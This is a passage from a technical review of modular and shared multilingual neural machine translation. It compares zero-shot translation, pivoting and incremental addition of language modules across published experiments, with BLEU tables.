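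Training on different wordings does not reliably prevent copying either. Tiedemann and Scherrer (2018), in *Measuring Semantic Abstraction of Multilingual NMT with Paraphrase Recognition and Generation Tasks*, trained shared models on Bible translations. When they asked for English output from English input, a task absent from the training data, their multilingual models copied at most 1.4% of Bible verses and 5.1% of everyday sentences exactly, ignoring case and punctuation. After they added pairs of different English translations of the same verse to the training data, the model copied more than 70% of its inputs.

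### Translating a sentence into itself

Training on autoencoding can teach a model to copy, so a model trained only to translate between different languages gives a fairer baseline. A shared model of this kind can take an English sentence with a tag that sets the output language to English, a combination it never saw in training. Qu, Ding and Watanabe (2024), in *Languages Transferred Within the Encoder*, call this an *identity pair*. They tested identity pairs in models trained on English-centred data, one on European Parliament text and one on TED talk transcripts.

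| Training data | Into itself | BLEU | From another language | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament | English | 73.49 | German to English | 44.04 |
| Parliament | German | 61.04 | English to German | 36.63 |
| Parliament | Portuguese | 71.97 | English to Portuguese | 46.24 |
| TED | English | 72.52 | German to English | 34.92 |
| TED | Turkish | 36.58 | English to Turkish | 14.81 |
| TED | Vietnamese | 59.26 | English to Vietnamese | 29.78 |

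Self-translation scored much higher than translation in every case, even though training included no autoencoding. According to Qu and colleagues, the models reproduced short sentences perfectly and changed a few words in long ones. The score of 36.58 for Turkish shows that a model does not automatically reproduce its input.

Qu and colleagues use identity pairs to approximate the best encoding a model can produce for a language. To study German-to-English translation, they compare the encodings of a German sentence and the matching English sentence, both tagged for English. This gives a fixed point of comparison, whereas earlier studies compared one imperfect translation direction with another.

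The method has limits, some of which Qu and colleagues state. It needs languages that occur in training both as source and as target. It also relies on a tag in the source sentence that identifies the target language, so the encoder can adapt its output to that language. Language-specific encoders have no such tag. Calling the encoding of an identity pair the best one for a language also assumes that it should preserve exact wording, which is not desirable in an interlingua.

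Large models can preserve a sentence's wording very closely without being trained to do so. Thompson and Post's model covered 39 languages and had about 745 million parameters. Although they had removed sentence pairs with a lot of copied text from the training data, the model's English-to-English output scored 82.8 BLEU against its input.

The same model could also paraphrase. In *Paraphrase Generation as Zero-Shot Multilingual Translation* (2020), Thompson and Post lowered the probability of any token that would continue a word sequence from the input, penalizing longer sequences much more. Human raters scored the paraphrases 87.5 out of 100 for similarity in meaning, compared with 81.0 for those from a model trained specifically to paraphrase, with both models set to change the wording equally. The encodings therefore held enough information about meaning for the decoder to express it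 in other words. A high self-translation score alone does not show whether an encoding contains meaning or only wording.

### Controls that would make the test more informative

A second human translation of the test set would provide a realistic ceiling. If the two human translations score 20 against each other, a translation score of 15 is close to the limit set by differences in wording, but if they score 50, it is well below that limit. The ceiling has to come from the same test set, so the 17.1 from Chinese news cannot be used for the Turkish–English results.

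A floor is just as useful, because the decoder can write fluent text without using the encoder. Researchers could measure it by giving the decoder the encoding of a different sentence, or by replacing every vector with the average over the test set. If the BLEU score hardly changes, the decoder is working as a language model. Shuffling the vectors within a sentence would not give a floor, because attention in a standard Transformer decoder computes a weighted sum, which does not depend on the order of its terms.

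A score based on meaning would reduce the penalty for valid rewording. Thompson and Post built one from their multilingual model. They give the model the reference as input and average the log probabilities that its decoder assigns to the tokens of the output being evaluated. Values closer to 0 are better. In their examples below, the reference is "Jason went to school at the University of Madrid".

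| Output | BLEU | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|
| An exact copy | 100.0 | −0.13 |
| "Jason attended the University of Madrid" | 41.1 | −0.57 |
| The same sentence with "will go" for "went" | 70.8 | −0.99 |
| The same sentence with "Berlin" for "Madrid" | 78.3 | −1.06 |

BLEU ranks the valid paraphrase last and the output with the wrong city second, while log probability ranks the paraphrase directly after the copy. But log probability is also higher for familiar wording. On the Chinese news texts, copies averaged −0.30 and the second human translation averaged −2.19. Log probability would therefore need a human ceiling too, and so might the language-model judges that have since replaced such metrics, if they give higher scores to outputs that resemble the reference.

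Researchers could also score a fixed output instead of comparing free outputs. Tiedemann and Scherrer gave the decoder a fixed English paraphrase and measured its *perplexity*, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the decoder chooses between at each step. On Bible verses, the model with the most languages reached 7.23, close to the 6.05 of a model trained directly on English paraphrases. On everyday sentences, which differ greatly from the Bible, its perplexity was 42.63.

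The same measurement would suit the Turkish–English model. Researchers could give the English decoder first the English encoding of a sentence and then the Turkish encoding, and compare the probabilities it assigns to a second human translation. Neither encoder's input would contain that wording, so the English encoder would lose most of the advantage it has in the A-T test.

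## Recombining encoders and decoders that never trained together

Pairing encoders with decoders they never trained with is a harder test than the Turkish–English comparison. It can also test the prediction, based on the graph of trained pairings, that a swap will fail unless a chain of jointly trained modules links the encoder to the decoder.

### A Spanish encoder with a French decoder

The 2016 model of Firat and colleagues had separate encoders and decoders that shared one attention component. It used recurrent networks, an older design that processes a sentence one token at a time. They trained it on 34.7 million Spanish–English and 65.8 million French–English sentence pairs.

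The model did about as well as single-direction models in the directions it had trained on. It scored 28.3 BLEU from Spanish to English and 23.4 from English to French, compared with 27.5 and 24.1 for the single-direction models. But direct translation from Spanish to French scored below 1, compared with 20.4 for pivoting through English.

Another of their experiments seems to support the opposite conclusion. They gave the English decoder a Spanish sentence and its French translation together. For each output word, the attention component computed one *context vector* (the weighted sum of an encoder's vectors) from each sentence, and the decoder used the average of the two. The sentences could have different numbers of tokens because the averaging came after the weighted sums. The model had never received two source sentences during training, yet it scored 31.4, compared with 28.3 from Spanish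 alone and 27.9 from French alone. Firat and colleagues suggested that training had encouraged the model to find a common space for its context vectors.

The two results are compatible because they involve different decoders. The English decoder had trained with both the Spanish and French encoders, so both had to produce vectors it could use. The French decoder had trained only with the English encoder, and nothing in the training made the Spanish encoder's vectors resemble the English encoder's.

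Suppose one number in the context vector marks tense. The Spanish and French encoders might both give values near 1 for the past, because that works with the English decoder. The English encoder might give −1 for the past, and the Spanish and French decoders would learn that convention instead. The French decoder would therefore treat a value of 0.8 from the Spanish encoder as present tense. Averaging that 0.8 with 1 from the French encoder gives 0.9, which the English decoder would still treat as past tense. Averaging it with −1 from the English encoder gives −0.1, so the information about tense almost disappears.

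Firat and colleagues also tried this last kind of average. They translated a Spanish sentence into English and gave the French decoder the average of the Spanish and English context vectors. This scored 10.4, about half the score from using the English translation alone.

The three-point gain into English is not by itself evidence of a common representation. The researchers also averaged the word probabilities of two entirely separate models, one for Spanish to English and one for French to English, and this scored 31.5, so a second source sentence can help even if the two encoders have nothing in common. It is more informative that the English decoder could use an average of vectors from two encoders, which means that the encoders were compatible for that decoder.

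The direct swap may have been harder because each decoder's output layer also received a label for the encoder in use, and the French decoder had never received the Spanish label during training. The unfamiliar label cannot be the main cause of the failure, because retraining only a copy of the attention component raised the direct translation score to 17.6, though this was still below the pivot score. Using the Spanish sentence together with its English translation beat pivoting, with a score of 21.5.

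### Modules from independent models

Firat and colleagues' modules belonged to the same system, but in 2019 Kim and colleagues combined modules from two Transformers that had trained independently. They joined the encoder of a French-to-English model, trained on 35 million sentence pairs, to the decoder of an English-to-German model, trained on 9.1 million. They also joined a German encoder to a Czech decoder in the same way. The scores below are for a test set of news articles.

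| Arrangement | French to German | German to Czech |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder and decoder from independent models | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Decoder trained on the frozen encoder | 11.5 | 6.5 |
| The same, with an encoder also trained on English | 18.0 | 16.5 |
| Shared model without data for the pair | 14.6 | 6.3 |
| Pivot translation through English | 17.9 | 19.5 |

The direct swap scored near zero, but the modules were still a useful starting point for more training. After training on about 270,000 French–German sentence pairs, the combined model scored 18.7, while a model trained only on those pairs scored 16.0. For German to Czech, with 230,000 pairs, the scores were 18.0 and 12.8. But the extra training could change all the weights, so these results don't show whether a simple change of coordinates would have been enough to make the swap work.

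For the second row, Kim and colleagues froze the encoder of a French-to-English model and trained a German decoder on it with English–German data. The encoder's vocabulary covered both French and English, so it could accept English tokens, but it had trained only on French sentences.

This is a weaker test of interchangeability than the direct swap, because the French encoder and the German decoder had now trained together, although only on English input. Only the combination of French input and German output was new. Kim and colleagues expect the method to work better for similar languages, which share many tokens. The lower score for German to Czech fits this, but Czech may simply be harder to produce.

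The third row adds autoencoding of damaged English sentences to the encoder's training. The French-to-German score then matched pivot translation, but the German-to-Czech score remained three points below pivoting. The researchers suspect that pivoting was so strong for Czech because they had 49 million English–Czech sentence pairs.

Training the encoder on English as well as French did not help when the German decoder still came from an independent model, because nothing in that training makes the decoder use the same coordinates as the encoder. The improvement in the third row therefore depended on training the decoder with that particular encoder.

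Outside translation, some frozen modules from separate training runs do work together without further training. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) describes such combinations for classification and image reconstruction. But like the review classifiers of Moschella and colleagues, these combinations rely on similarities to a fixed set of examples, which gives the modules a shared interface that Kim and colleagues' modules lacked.

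### Withholding language pairs

Escolano and colleagues ran the most direct test of the graph in 2022. They trained systems with separate modules for English, German, French and Spanish on European Parliament debates, and left out the data for certain language pairs. One system had only English-centred data. Three others each had a second hub language too, so only one pair lacked data. The table compares these systems with one trained on all pairs.

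| Direction | English as the only hub | English and a second hub | Data for all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| German to Spanish | 0.32 | 22.21 (French) | 25.02 |
| Spanish to German | 0.11 | 16.50 (French) | 20.31 |
| German to French | 0.35 | 21.87 (Spanish) | 25.49 |
| French to German | 0.16 | 16.06 (Spanish) | 19.97 |
| Spanish to French | 0.33 | 26.92 (German) | 30.08 |
| French to Spanish | 0.21 | 26.65 (German) | 29.07 |

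The first two rows depend on correcting a mistake in the article. It names German–French as the missing pair in the system with English and French as hubs, but French needs German–French data to be a hub. In this system, scores fall for German–Spanish, which a later passage also treats as the untrained pair.

The results fit the graph's prediction for both one hub and two. With German as the second hub, for example, a chain connects the Spanish encoder to the French decoder through the English decoder and then the German encoder.

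The failure could not have been predicted from the scores in the trained directions. Translation into and out of English averaged 26.6 BLEU with English as the only hub, compared with 26.7 for the same directions in the system trained on all pairs.

Escolano and colleagues describe the systems with two hubs as achieving almost full performance. This is fair across all the directions the systems were trained on, but in the directions without training data, scores averaged 3.3 BLEU lower than when all pairs had data. The article reports no pivot scores for these systems, so it is unclear whether direct translation was better than going through English.

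The experiment also does not show how small a link between the two halves of the graph would be enough. A second hub adds data for two language pairs, but one pair should be enough to join them. For example, adding German–French to the English-centred data should make Spanish to French start to work, but Escolano and colleagues did not try this.

The modules in the system with only English-centred data did share some parameters. Each language's encoder and decoder used the same table of starting vectors for tokens, called *tied embeddings*. In the 2020 experiments of Escolano and colleagues, tying raised the average score from 23.1 to 25.8 BLEU when the system had data for all pairs. In the English-centred system, it connected the English encoder to the English decoder, which lie in different halves of the graph, but the scores between the other languages stayed near zero.

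A likely reason is that tied embeddings constrain how the decoder represents its own words, but not the form of encoder output it needs. The decoder reads that output through separate attention matrices, which can adapt to any coordinates. The shared attention component in Firat and colleagues' model was too weak a constraint for a similar reason.

Lyu and colleagues trained their modules on all directions between different languages, but never from a language to itself. The English encoder and English decoder had therefore never trained together, although both had trained with the modules of the other languages. When paired, they reproduced English sentences with a BLEU score of 75.6 in a three-language system and 82.6 in a four-language system. Reproducing a sentence is easier than translating it, but the decoder still had to recover the exact words from an unfamiliar encoder's output.

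### The comparison with shared models

Escolano and colleagues (2022) also report scores for a shared model, supposedly trained on the same English-centred data. In the six translation directions without training data, it scored between 19.2 and 29.5 BLEU, while the separate modules scored below 0.4. They conclude that a shared model does not have this problem.

These shared-model scores are not reliable. All twelve, for trained and untrained directions, match scores in the researchers' 2020 paper to two decimal places, but those scores were for a shared model with untied embeddings that had trained on every language pair. The researchers most likely copied the wrong results into the later table. The other columns support this, because the shared models with a second hub scored lower in 35 of 36 comparisons, even though they supposedly had more data.

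The scores for the shared models with two hubs don't match those in the earlier paper, so this error does not affect them. On the pairs without data, these models scored 1.0 BLEU higher on average than the separate modules. Sharing therefore seems to give a small advantage even when the graph is connected.

Other experiments better show what shared models can do with English-centred data. In *Cross-lingual Pre-training Based Transfer for Zero-shot Neural Machine Translation* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), a shared model scored 27.1 BLEU from French to Spanish, compared with 32.3 for pivot translation. It scored 21.4 from German to French, compared with 27.8, and 9.3 from Romanian to German, compared with 14.7. In the experiments of Liao and colleagues, a shared model averaged 27.3 on European Parliament text and 28.0 on United Nations text, about 2.5 and 6 points below pivoting. Shared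 models thus avoid the near-total failure of separate modules but still translate worse than a pivot system.

Ji and colleagues closed the gap by first training the encoder to guess missing words in both the source language and English, partly with the help of translations. They then froze some of its layers, trained the model to translate from English, and had it translate from the source language instead. The best version scored 37.0, 30.7 and 15.6 in the three directions, higher than pivoting in each. As in Kim and colleagues' second method, the encoder and decoder had trained together, and only the combination of languages was new.

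A more recent experiment, in *MultiSlav* (2025), suggests that a shared model for closely related languages may lose almost nothing when it has no training data for one pair. The paper covers translation between Czech, Polish, Slovak and Slovene. Removing all Slovak–Slovene data lowered the COMET score from 90.1 to 90.0 for Slovak to Slovene, and from 90.0 to 89.9 in the other direction. Dedicated models trained on Slovak–Slovene data scored lower, at 89.4 and 89.1. Czech and Polish still had data with every other language, so the setup resembles Escolano and colleagues' systems with two hubs. However, the models had no separate modules to swap, and a COMET difference is not directly comparable with a BLEU difference.

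### Autoencoding as a link

Autoencoding should also connect the graph, and Liao and colleagues measured its effect in a model whose encoders shared six of nine layers. When trained only to translate, the model averaged 0.56 BLEU between languages other than English. Adding plain autoencoding raised the average to 12.1, and damaging the sentences the model had to reconstruct raised it to 30.6. The trained directions stayed at about 33 throughout.

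The score of 0.56 also shows that sharing most of the encoder is not enough by itself. English and the other languages still went to different decoders, so the shared layers could represent English differently from the other languages without increasing the loss.

Autoencoding without shared layers was not enough either. In a smaller version of the model, still trained on damaged sentences, the average score for translation between languages other than English fell from 31.5 to 13.3 when the encoders shared no layers. The average for the trained directions barely changed, from 31.9 to 31.6.

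These were single training runs. Mickus, Vázquez and Attieh (2024), in *I Have an Attention Bridge to Sell You*, made a more controlled comparison. They trained six designs three times each on United Nations documents in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish, with autoencoding for every language. The number of layers and the amount of training data were the same for every design. All the parallel data included English in one set of experiments and Arabic in another. The table gives the average BLEU scores in the directions without parallel data.

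| Encoders | Decoders | English as hub | Arabic as hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | Separate | 11.7 | 13.9 |
| Separate, except for the last layer | Separate | 11.9 | 12.8 |
| Separate, followed by a shared fixed-size layer | Separate | 11.8 | 13.7 |
| Separate | Shared | 11.0 | 12.5 |
| Shared | Separate | 17.9 | 21.4 |
| Shared | Shared | 17.6 | 23.4 |

The fully separate modules did much better than those of Escolano and colleagues with English-centred data, as expected from the graph, but far worse than the designs with a shared encoder. In the trained directions, however, they scored 34.5 with English as the hub, slightly above the fully shared model's 33.1. The scores with Arabic as the hub are higher partly because the untrained directions then include English, which is easier to translate into.

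The second and third designs test a *bridge*, a shared component at the end of otherwise separate encoders. The fixed-size version turns every sentence into 50 vectors. Bridges made almost no difference here, although earlier researchers had argued that they encourage a common representation and so help with untrained pairs. Mickus and colleagues concluded from a regression that bridges make generalisation to untrained pairs worse, but the averages in the table show at most a small loss.

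The graph helps explain why autoencoding is only a partial remedy. A trained link limits how far two modules can drift apart, but it does not force all the encoders to use the same coordinates. An English decoder that trains with both English and French encoders can learn to tell their vectors apart and handle each kind correctly. Plain autoencoding makes this especially easy, because the decoder can copy from English encodings and translate from French ones. The French encoder's vectors may still not work with a Spanish decoder that has trained only on English and Spanish encodings.

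The two studies had different results with shared decoders. When Liao and colleagues kept the encoders separate but shared six of the ten decoder layers, the average in untrained directions was 26.2, compared with 13.3 for separate decoders. They also changed which decoder layers used the encoder's output, but such changes made a difference of less than two points in their other tests. Mickus and colleagues found no benefit from a fully shared decoder. One possible reason is that Liao and colleagues damaged the sentences for autoencoding, while Mickus and colleagues mention only ordinary autoencoding. Another is that Liao and colleagues used English, German, French and Spanish, which are much more alike than the six languages of the United Nations that Mickus and colleagues used. Neither study varied these two factors separately for models with a shared decoder.

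## Adding a language against frozen modules

Modules that train jointly can all adapt to one another, but when developers add a language to a finished system, only the new module can adapt. The question is whether training it with one existing module is enough to make it work with all the others.

### How incremental training works

Suppose a system has encoders and decoders for English, German, French and Spanish, and its developers obtain Russian–English sentence pairs. They can add a Russian encoder as follows.

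1. Connect a new, untrained encoder to the finished English decoder and freeze the decoder.
2. Run Russian sentences through both modules and compute the loss against the English translations.
3. Pass the error signal back through the decoder, but change only the encoder's weights.
4. Repeat until translation into English stops improving on held-out sentences.
5. Connect the encoder to the German, French and Spanish decoders without any more training.

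To add a Russian decoder, they freeze the English encoder and train the decoder on the same sentence pairs in the other direction. The new decoder can then translate the vectors produced by the German, French and Spanish encoders.

At this stage, Escolano and colleagues used only translation error as the loss, even when they had trained the initial system with an added term that rewards similar vectors. The English side of the new data has to use the old English vocabulary, because the frozen module can process only those tokens. The quality of the existing directions doesn't change, and the order in which developers add languages makes no difference.

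### Direct translation against pivoting

The first experiments, in 2019, started from two-language systems trained with the five-term loss and added only encoders. The pivot scores come from pairs of ordinary Transformers.

| Initial system | New encoder and its frozen partner | Untrained direction | Direct | Pivot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish–English | French, with the English decoder | French to Spanish | 19.10 | 29.09 |
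| Spanish–English | German, with the English decoder | German to Spanish | 10.92 | 21.74 |
| Turkish–English | Kazakh, with the English decoder | Kazakh to Turkish | 4.36 | 4.74 |
| Russian–English | Kazakh, with the Russian decoder | Kazakh to English | 5.58 | 16.62 |

The French and German encoders worked well with the frozen English decoder they had trained with, scoring 30.93 and 27.63, compared with 31.81 and 28.96 for dedicated models. But with the Spanish decoder they scored ten or more points below pivoting, so a good score with the decoder used in training is weak evidence of how well an encoder will work with others.

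The gap for Kazakh to Turkish is small, but both scores are low. Both routes started from a very weak Kazakh encoder, which was trained on only about 100,000 sentence pairs and scored 4.44 into English.

In the last experiment, Escolano and colleagues trained the Kazakh encoder on about 4.2 million Kazakh–Russian pairs. They also pivoted through Russian using the system's own modules. The Kazakh encoder and Russian decoder produced Russian text, which the Russian encoder and English decoder then translated into English. This scored 13.69, compared with 5.58 for direct translation from Kazakh to English. Both routes begin with the same Kazakh encoder and end with the same English decoder, so the Kazakh vectors must have contained much more information than the English decoder could use directly.

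The researchers point out that 5.58 is still better than the 2.32 scored by a model trained on the small Kazakh–English collection, but this supports direct translation only where pivoting is impossible or too slow. Pivoting also remains useful with newer models. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) reports that prompting a large language model to go through English improves its translations between distant languages.

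### Starting from four languages

In experiments published between 2020 and 2022, Escolano and colleagues added Russian to their system for English, German, French and Spanish. They had trained the initial modules in all twelve directions, without autoencoding or a distance term, and then trained the Russian modules on a million Russian–English pairs. For comparison, they retrained a shared model from scratch with the Russian data included.

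| Direction | Separate modules | Shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Russian to English (trained) | 27.54 | 24.62 |
| English to Russian (trained) | 23.94 | 20.03 |
| Russian to German | 13.77 | 16.52 |
| Russian to Spanish | 21.08 | 23.12 |
| Russian to French | 19.85 | 22.04 |
| German to Russian | 16.99 | 17.27 |
| Spanish to Russian | 18.46 | 18.78 |
| French to Russian | 17.47 | 17.83 |

In the trained directions, the separate modules scored about three to four points higher than the shared model. They also beat dedicated models, which scored 26.36 from Russian to English and 22.86 from English to Russian. The frozen English modules therefore helped, even though they were trained on parliamentary debates and the Russian data came from other sources. Adding Russian took one day, whereas retraining the shared model took a week.

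In the untrained directions, the separate modules scored 1.3 BLEU lower on average than the shared model. Nearly all of this loss comes from the new encoder, since translation from Russian was 2.3 points worse and translation into Russian only 0.3 points worse. Escolano and colleagues give no scores for translating to or from Russian through English, so the results don't show whether direct translation was better.

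Lyu and colleagues did compare the two. Their initial system covered German, English, Spanish and Dutch, with 250,000 sentence pairs for each language pair. They added French by training its modules against the frozen English ones, then repeated the experiment with German–French data as well. Each dedicated model in the last column trained on 250,000 sentence pairs for its translation direction.

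| Direction | Pivot | French added with English | French added with English and German | Dedicated model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German to French | 25.42 | 26.37 | (trained) | 26.91 |
| French to German | 19.53 | 19.08 | (trained) | 20.86 |
| Spanish to French | 30.37 | 31.91 | 32.91 | 32.90 |
| French to Spanish | 30.87 | 32.22 | 33.34 | 33.70 |
| Dutch to French | 23.52 | 24.31 | 25.65 | 24.81 |
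| French to Dutch | 22.06 | 22.15 | 23.44 | 22.97 |

Direct translation beat pivoting in five of the six directions. Initializing the new modules with the English modules' weights instead of random ones raised the scores by another 0.5 points on average, and direct translation then beat pivoting in all six. The second partner language added about 1.2 points in the remaining directions, though it also doubled the French training data.

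These results are far better than the ten-point deficits of 2019, probably in part because the initial modules had trained with more languages. But the test text also differed. Lyu and colleagues tested on the same kind of text they trained on, whereas Escolano and colleagues tested on news.

Lyu and colleagues tested the effect of the number of languages separately by training systems with three to six. They averaged each sentence's encoder vectors and measured the cosine similarity between the averages for translations of the same sentence, where 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction. The mean similarity rose from 0.71 with three languages to 0.81 with six. Translation in the six directions shared by all the systems also improved, from 26.8 to 27.5 BLEU. The score for reproducing English sentences with the English encoder and decoder rose by seven points with the fourth language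 but hardly changed after that, at 83.1 with five languages and 82.8 with six. Each added language also gave every existing module new sentence pairs to train on, so some of the improvement may come from the extra text.

### Fine-tuning the modules afterwards

Freezing protects the old modules, but developers may later want to improve them with the new data. Escolano and colleagues tested this by training the Russian and English modules further on Russian–English data, with none of them frozen. The German, French and Spanish modules stayed unchanged, so the further training could have made them incompatible with the English ones.

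Translation between English and the three other languages improved in all six directions, by 0.6 to 1.7 points. German to English, for example, rose from 24.54 to 26.25. When the researchers trained the shared model further on the same data, its scores in these directions fell to between 1.7 and 5.3.

This is some evidence of a robust intermediate space, but not the proof the researchers take it to be. The Russian modules already fitted the English ones, so further training was unlikely to change much about how the English modules used the vectors, and Russian to English improved by only 0.4 points. The larger gains elsewhere probably came from the new English text, which may have been closer than parliamentary debates to the news in the test set. The published scores also cover only directions into and out of English. Russian to German would have been a stricter test, because fine-tuning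 changed the Russian encoder without using the German decoder.

Further training on German–English data did not harm the shared model, so training on a single language pair is not enough to make it forget the other pairs. Escolano and colleagues suspect that the model collapsed because its common table of token vectors became inconsistent when training concentrated on Cyrillic text.

### Shared layers between the modules

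Another way to make modules compatible is to pass everything through a component that all languages share. In *A neural interlingua for multilingual machine translation*, Lu, Keung and colleagues (2018) placed a shared recurrent layer between separate encoders and decoders. This layer turned every sentence, whatever its length, into 50 vectors, and the decoders received the source sentence only through these vectors.

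With English-centred data, French–Russian translation scored below 1 BLEU even with the shared layer. The researchers attribute this to the language pairs used in training, because no decoder ever used the output of both the German and the English encoder.

With autoencoding, six untrained directions between United Nations languages averaged 23.0 BLEU, compared with 27.5 for pivoting and 10.4 for a shared model. However, Lu and colleagues took the pivoting and shared-model figures from an earlier study, so the models differed in more than their design. They also did not train a version with autoencoding but no shared layer, which would have shown what the layer contributed.

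Liao and colleagues tested incremental training on their model, whose encoders shared the top six of nine layers. To add a language, they froze all existing modules and trained three new encoder layers and a new decoder. They did this three times, adding German, French or Spanish last. The untrained directions averaged between 30.8 and 31.0 BLEU, just below the 31.2 of joint training and still above pivoting. Adding a language took half a day instead of three days.

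The frozen shared layers probably made the new encoder's task easier. Its three layers had to produce output that the six shared layers could process, and those six then produced the kind of vectors that the decoders had been trained on.

The controlled comparison by Mickus and colleagues is a reason to doubt that any shared layer is enough. Sharing only the last encoder layer made almost no difference in untrained directions, whereas sharing the whole encoder helped a great deal. Results were similar on a second collection of texts, OPUS-100, where average BLEU in untrained directions was 6.6 for fully separate modules, 7.7 and 6.4 for the two designs with a shared last layer, and 11.8 for the design with a shared encoder. Models trained on United Nations text and tested on OPUS-100 showed the same pattern, with 8.2 for separate modules, 8.4 and 8.2 for a shared last layer, and 13.6 for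 a shared encoder.

In their regression, shared last layers have a net effect of about −0.3 points in untrained directions. This combines a gain of 4.4 points in all directions with a further penalty of 4.8 points in untrained ones, so the penalty alone overstates the harm. The average scores don't show the general gain, since the designs scored nearly the same in trained directions.

The two studies are easier to reconcile if the number of shared layers matters. Liao and colleagues varied how many encoder layers were shared in a smaller model, which had eight encoder layers and also shared some decoder layers. The untrained directions averaged 26.2 BLEU with no shared encoder layers, 27.3 with two, 28.9 with four, 29.9 with six and 30.1 with eight. At that rate, sharing a single layer would add about half a point. Mickus and colleagues did not add languages incrementally, so their results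 apply directly only to joint training.

A model can share layers among only some of its languages. In *Transformer-Encoder Trees for Efficient Multilingual Machine Translation and Speech Translation*, Guan and Whitehill (2025) arranged layers in a tree so that similar target languages share more of them. The tree used 66% fewer parameters than a simple design for translating one language into many, and it improved accuracy for languages with little data.

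### Why a new encoder loses more than a new decoder

The gap between new encoders and new decoders also appears with languages other than Russian. The table below gives the average loss in untrained directions for four comparisons, calculated from the published scores. The second row comes from Escolano and colleagues' 2020 models without tied embeddings.

| Language added | Compared with | Loss with new encoder | Loss with new decoder |
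|---|---|---|---|
| Russian, tied embeddings | Shared model | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| Russian, untied embeddings | Shared model | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| French, by Lyu and colleagues | Joint training of all five languages | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| German, French or Spanish, by Liao and colleagues | Joint training of all four languages | 0.5 | 0.0 |

The new encoder loses more in every row. The first row exaggerates the difference, because the Russian decoder also had a larger advantage over the shared model in its trained direction (3.9 points, compared with 2.9 for the encoder), which accounts for about half of the gap. The third row is a fairer comparison, because the new encoder and decoder were almost equally good in their trained directions, but the gap there is under one point. Most of these scores come from single training runs.

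This kind of asymmetry is to be expected, although my explanation is inferred from how the training works and is not a published result. A new Russian encoder trains only with the English decoder, so training barely corrects its vectors along directions that this decoder does not use. The frozen German decoder may rely on those directions, and it cannot adapt.

A new Russian decoder has an easier task than a new Russian encoder. It trains on the English encoder's vectors, and the German encoder's vectors are similar because the two encoders trained jointly with the same French and Spanish decoders. A new encoder has to produce vectors that suit several decoders, but it trains with only one of them.

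New decoders can still make smaller errors. The English encoder has no reliable information about whether "you" is familiar or polite, so a Russian decoder trained with it cannot learn how the German encoder marks the difference. The decoder may produce the wrong pronoun in an otherwise good translation.

If this explanation is right, a second frozen partner should help a new encoder more than a new decoder. In the experiment by Lyu and colleagues, a second partner helped both by about the same amount. This result supports training with more partners but doesn't confirm the explanation for why new encoders lose more.

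These experiments include no results for translation between two languages that were both added later. Such a pair would combine a new encoder and a new decoder that had never been trained together, each trained with at most one or two of the original modules.

### Freezing modules from the start

The initial modules always train with partners that can adapt, but a new module has to work with a frozen one. Escolano, Costa-jussà and colleagues tried to remove this difference by also freezing some modules during joint training (*Training Multilingual Machine Translation by Alternately Freezing Language-Specific Encoders-Decoders*, 2020).

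Four languages make six language pairs. In two pairs, both languages' modules learned as usual. In the other four, one language's modules stayed frozen while the other's learned. For example, if English was frozen in German-English batches, the German encoder had to produce vectors that suited the English decoder as it was. The English modules still learned from other pairs.

The method improved the initial system but not the later addition of languages, which was its purpose. Across the twelve initial directions, the best schedule raised the average from 23.1 to 24.6 BLEU. When the researchers then added Russian, translation into English scored 25.08 with the method and 25.52 without it, and five of the six untrained directions were also worse with it. The average for translation from Russian into German, Spanish and French fell from 16.5 to 14.9, while the average in the opposite direction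 fell only from 15.1 to 14.9.

The largest drop, from 18.71 to 15.31, was for Russian to Spanish. Only the Spanish modules had trained with the English ones without any freezing. Escolano and colleagues suggest that this let the modules rely on features specific to English and Spanish, which helped translation between those two languages but not with a language added later. Tying each language's embeddings was simpler, improved the initial system more, and raised the scores in all the Russian directions.

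### Adding a speech encoder

A new encoder can also take speech as input. In *Enabling Zero-Shot Multilingual Spoken Language Translation with Language-Specific Encoders and Decoders* (2020), Escolano, Costa-jussà and colleagues added an encoder for spoken English to their four-language text system. Speech produces far more vectors than text, so three layers first shortened the speech sequence to an eighth of its length, which was still about twice as long as the corresponding text.

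The researchers trained the encoder first on speech recognition and then on recorded talks against one frozen text decoder. In the trained directions, it scored about five points below systems whose encoder and decoder were trained together for speech translation. The researchers then added an *adapter*, a small network at the end of the encoder that expands each vector to at least 4,096 numbers, reduces it back to 512 and adds the result to the original vector. This closed nearly all of the gap. The scores below are for the encoder with the adapter, except the last row, which is for a *cascade* that transcribes the speech and then translates the text.

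| Frozen decoder used in training | Into German | Into French | Into Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 15.48 (trained) | 13.48 | 10.61 |
| French | 9.41 | 25.04 (trained) | 11.25 |
| Spanish | 8.13 | 14.46 | 19.26 (trained) |
| English (transcription only) | 5.58 | 8.27 | 5.64 |
| None (cascade) | 17.30 | 27.15 | 21.29 |

When paired with decoders that were not used in its training, the speech encoder reached only about a quarter to a little over half of the cascade's score. A cascade resembles pivoting because it also passes through text, and here too, going through text worked better.

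The adapter's effect fits the explanation for why new encoders are weak. It added an average of 5.2 points in the trained directions but only 1.4 in the untrained ones. When the encoder had trained only on transcription, the adapter slightly improved transcription but lowered translation scores by an average of 1.6 points. Escolano and colleagues attribute this to differences between the tasks; for example, a transcript keeps the order of the spoken words. The extra capacity may also have helped the encoder suit its one frozen decoder in ways that did not help the others.

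Researchers still combine frozen and trainable parts in this way, now often with large pretrained models. *MAMMOTH* (2024), the software that Mickus and colleagues used, supports most of the modular designs proposed since 2020. *OmniFusion* (2025) connects a frozen model for audio and images to a language model specialised in translation. A trained part between them selects vectors from several layers of the frozen model and converts them for the language model. Vectors from early and middle layers worked best.

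*Low Language Transfer Speech-to-Text* (2026) tested which half of a speech recogniser has to learn a new language. For Qwen3-ASR 0.6B, whose decoder can attend to the whole recording, the error rate was 18.2 when both halves were trained, 19.6 with the decoder frozen and 21.0 with the encoder frozen. Either half could therefore learn most of the language alone. But in Parakeet, whose decoder receives the audio one short frame at a time, freezing the encoder left the error rate at 53.5, barely better than before training. So how well a new module works with a frozen one also depends on how much of the encoder's output the decoder can use at once.

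## Joining modules with a learned map or an agreed interface

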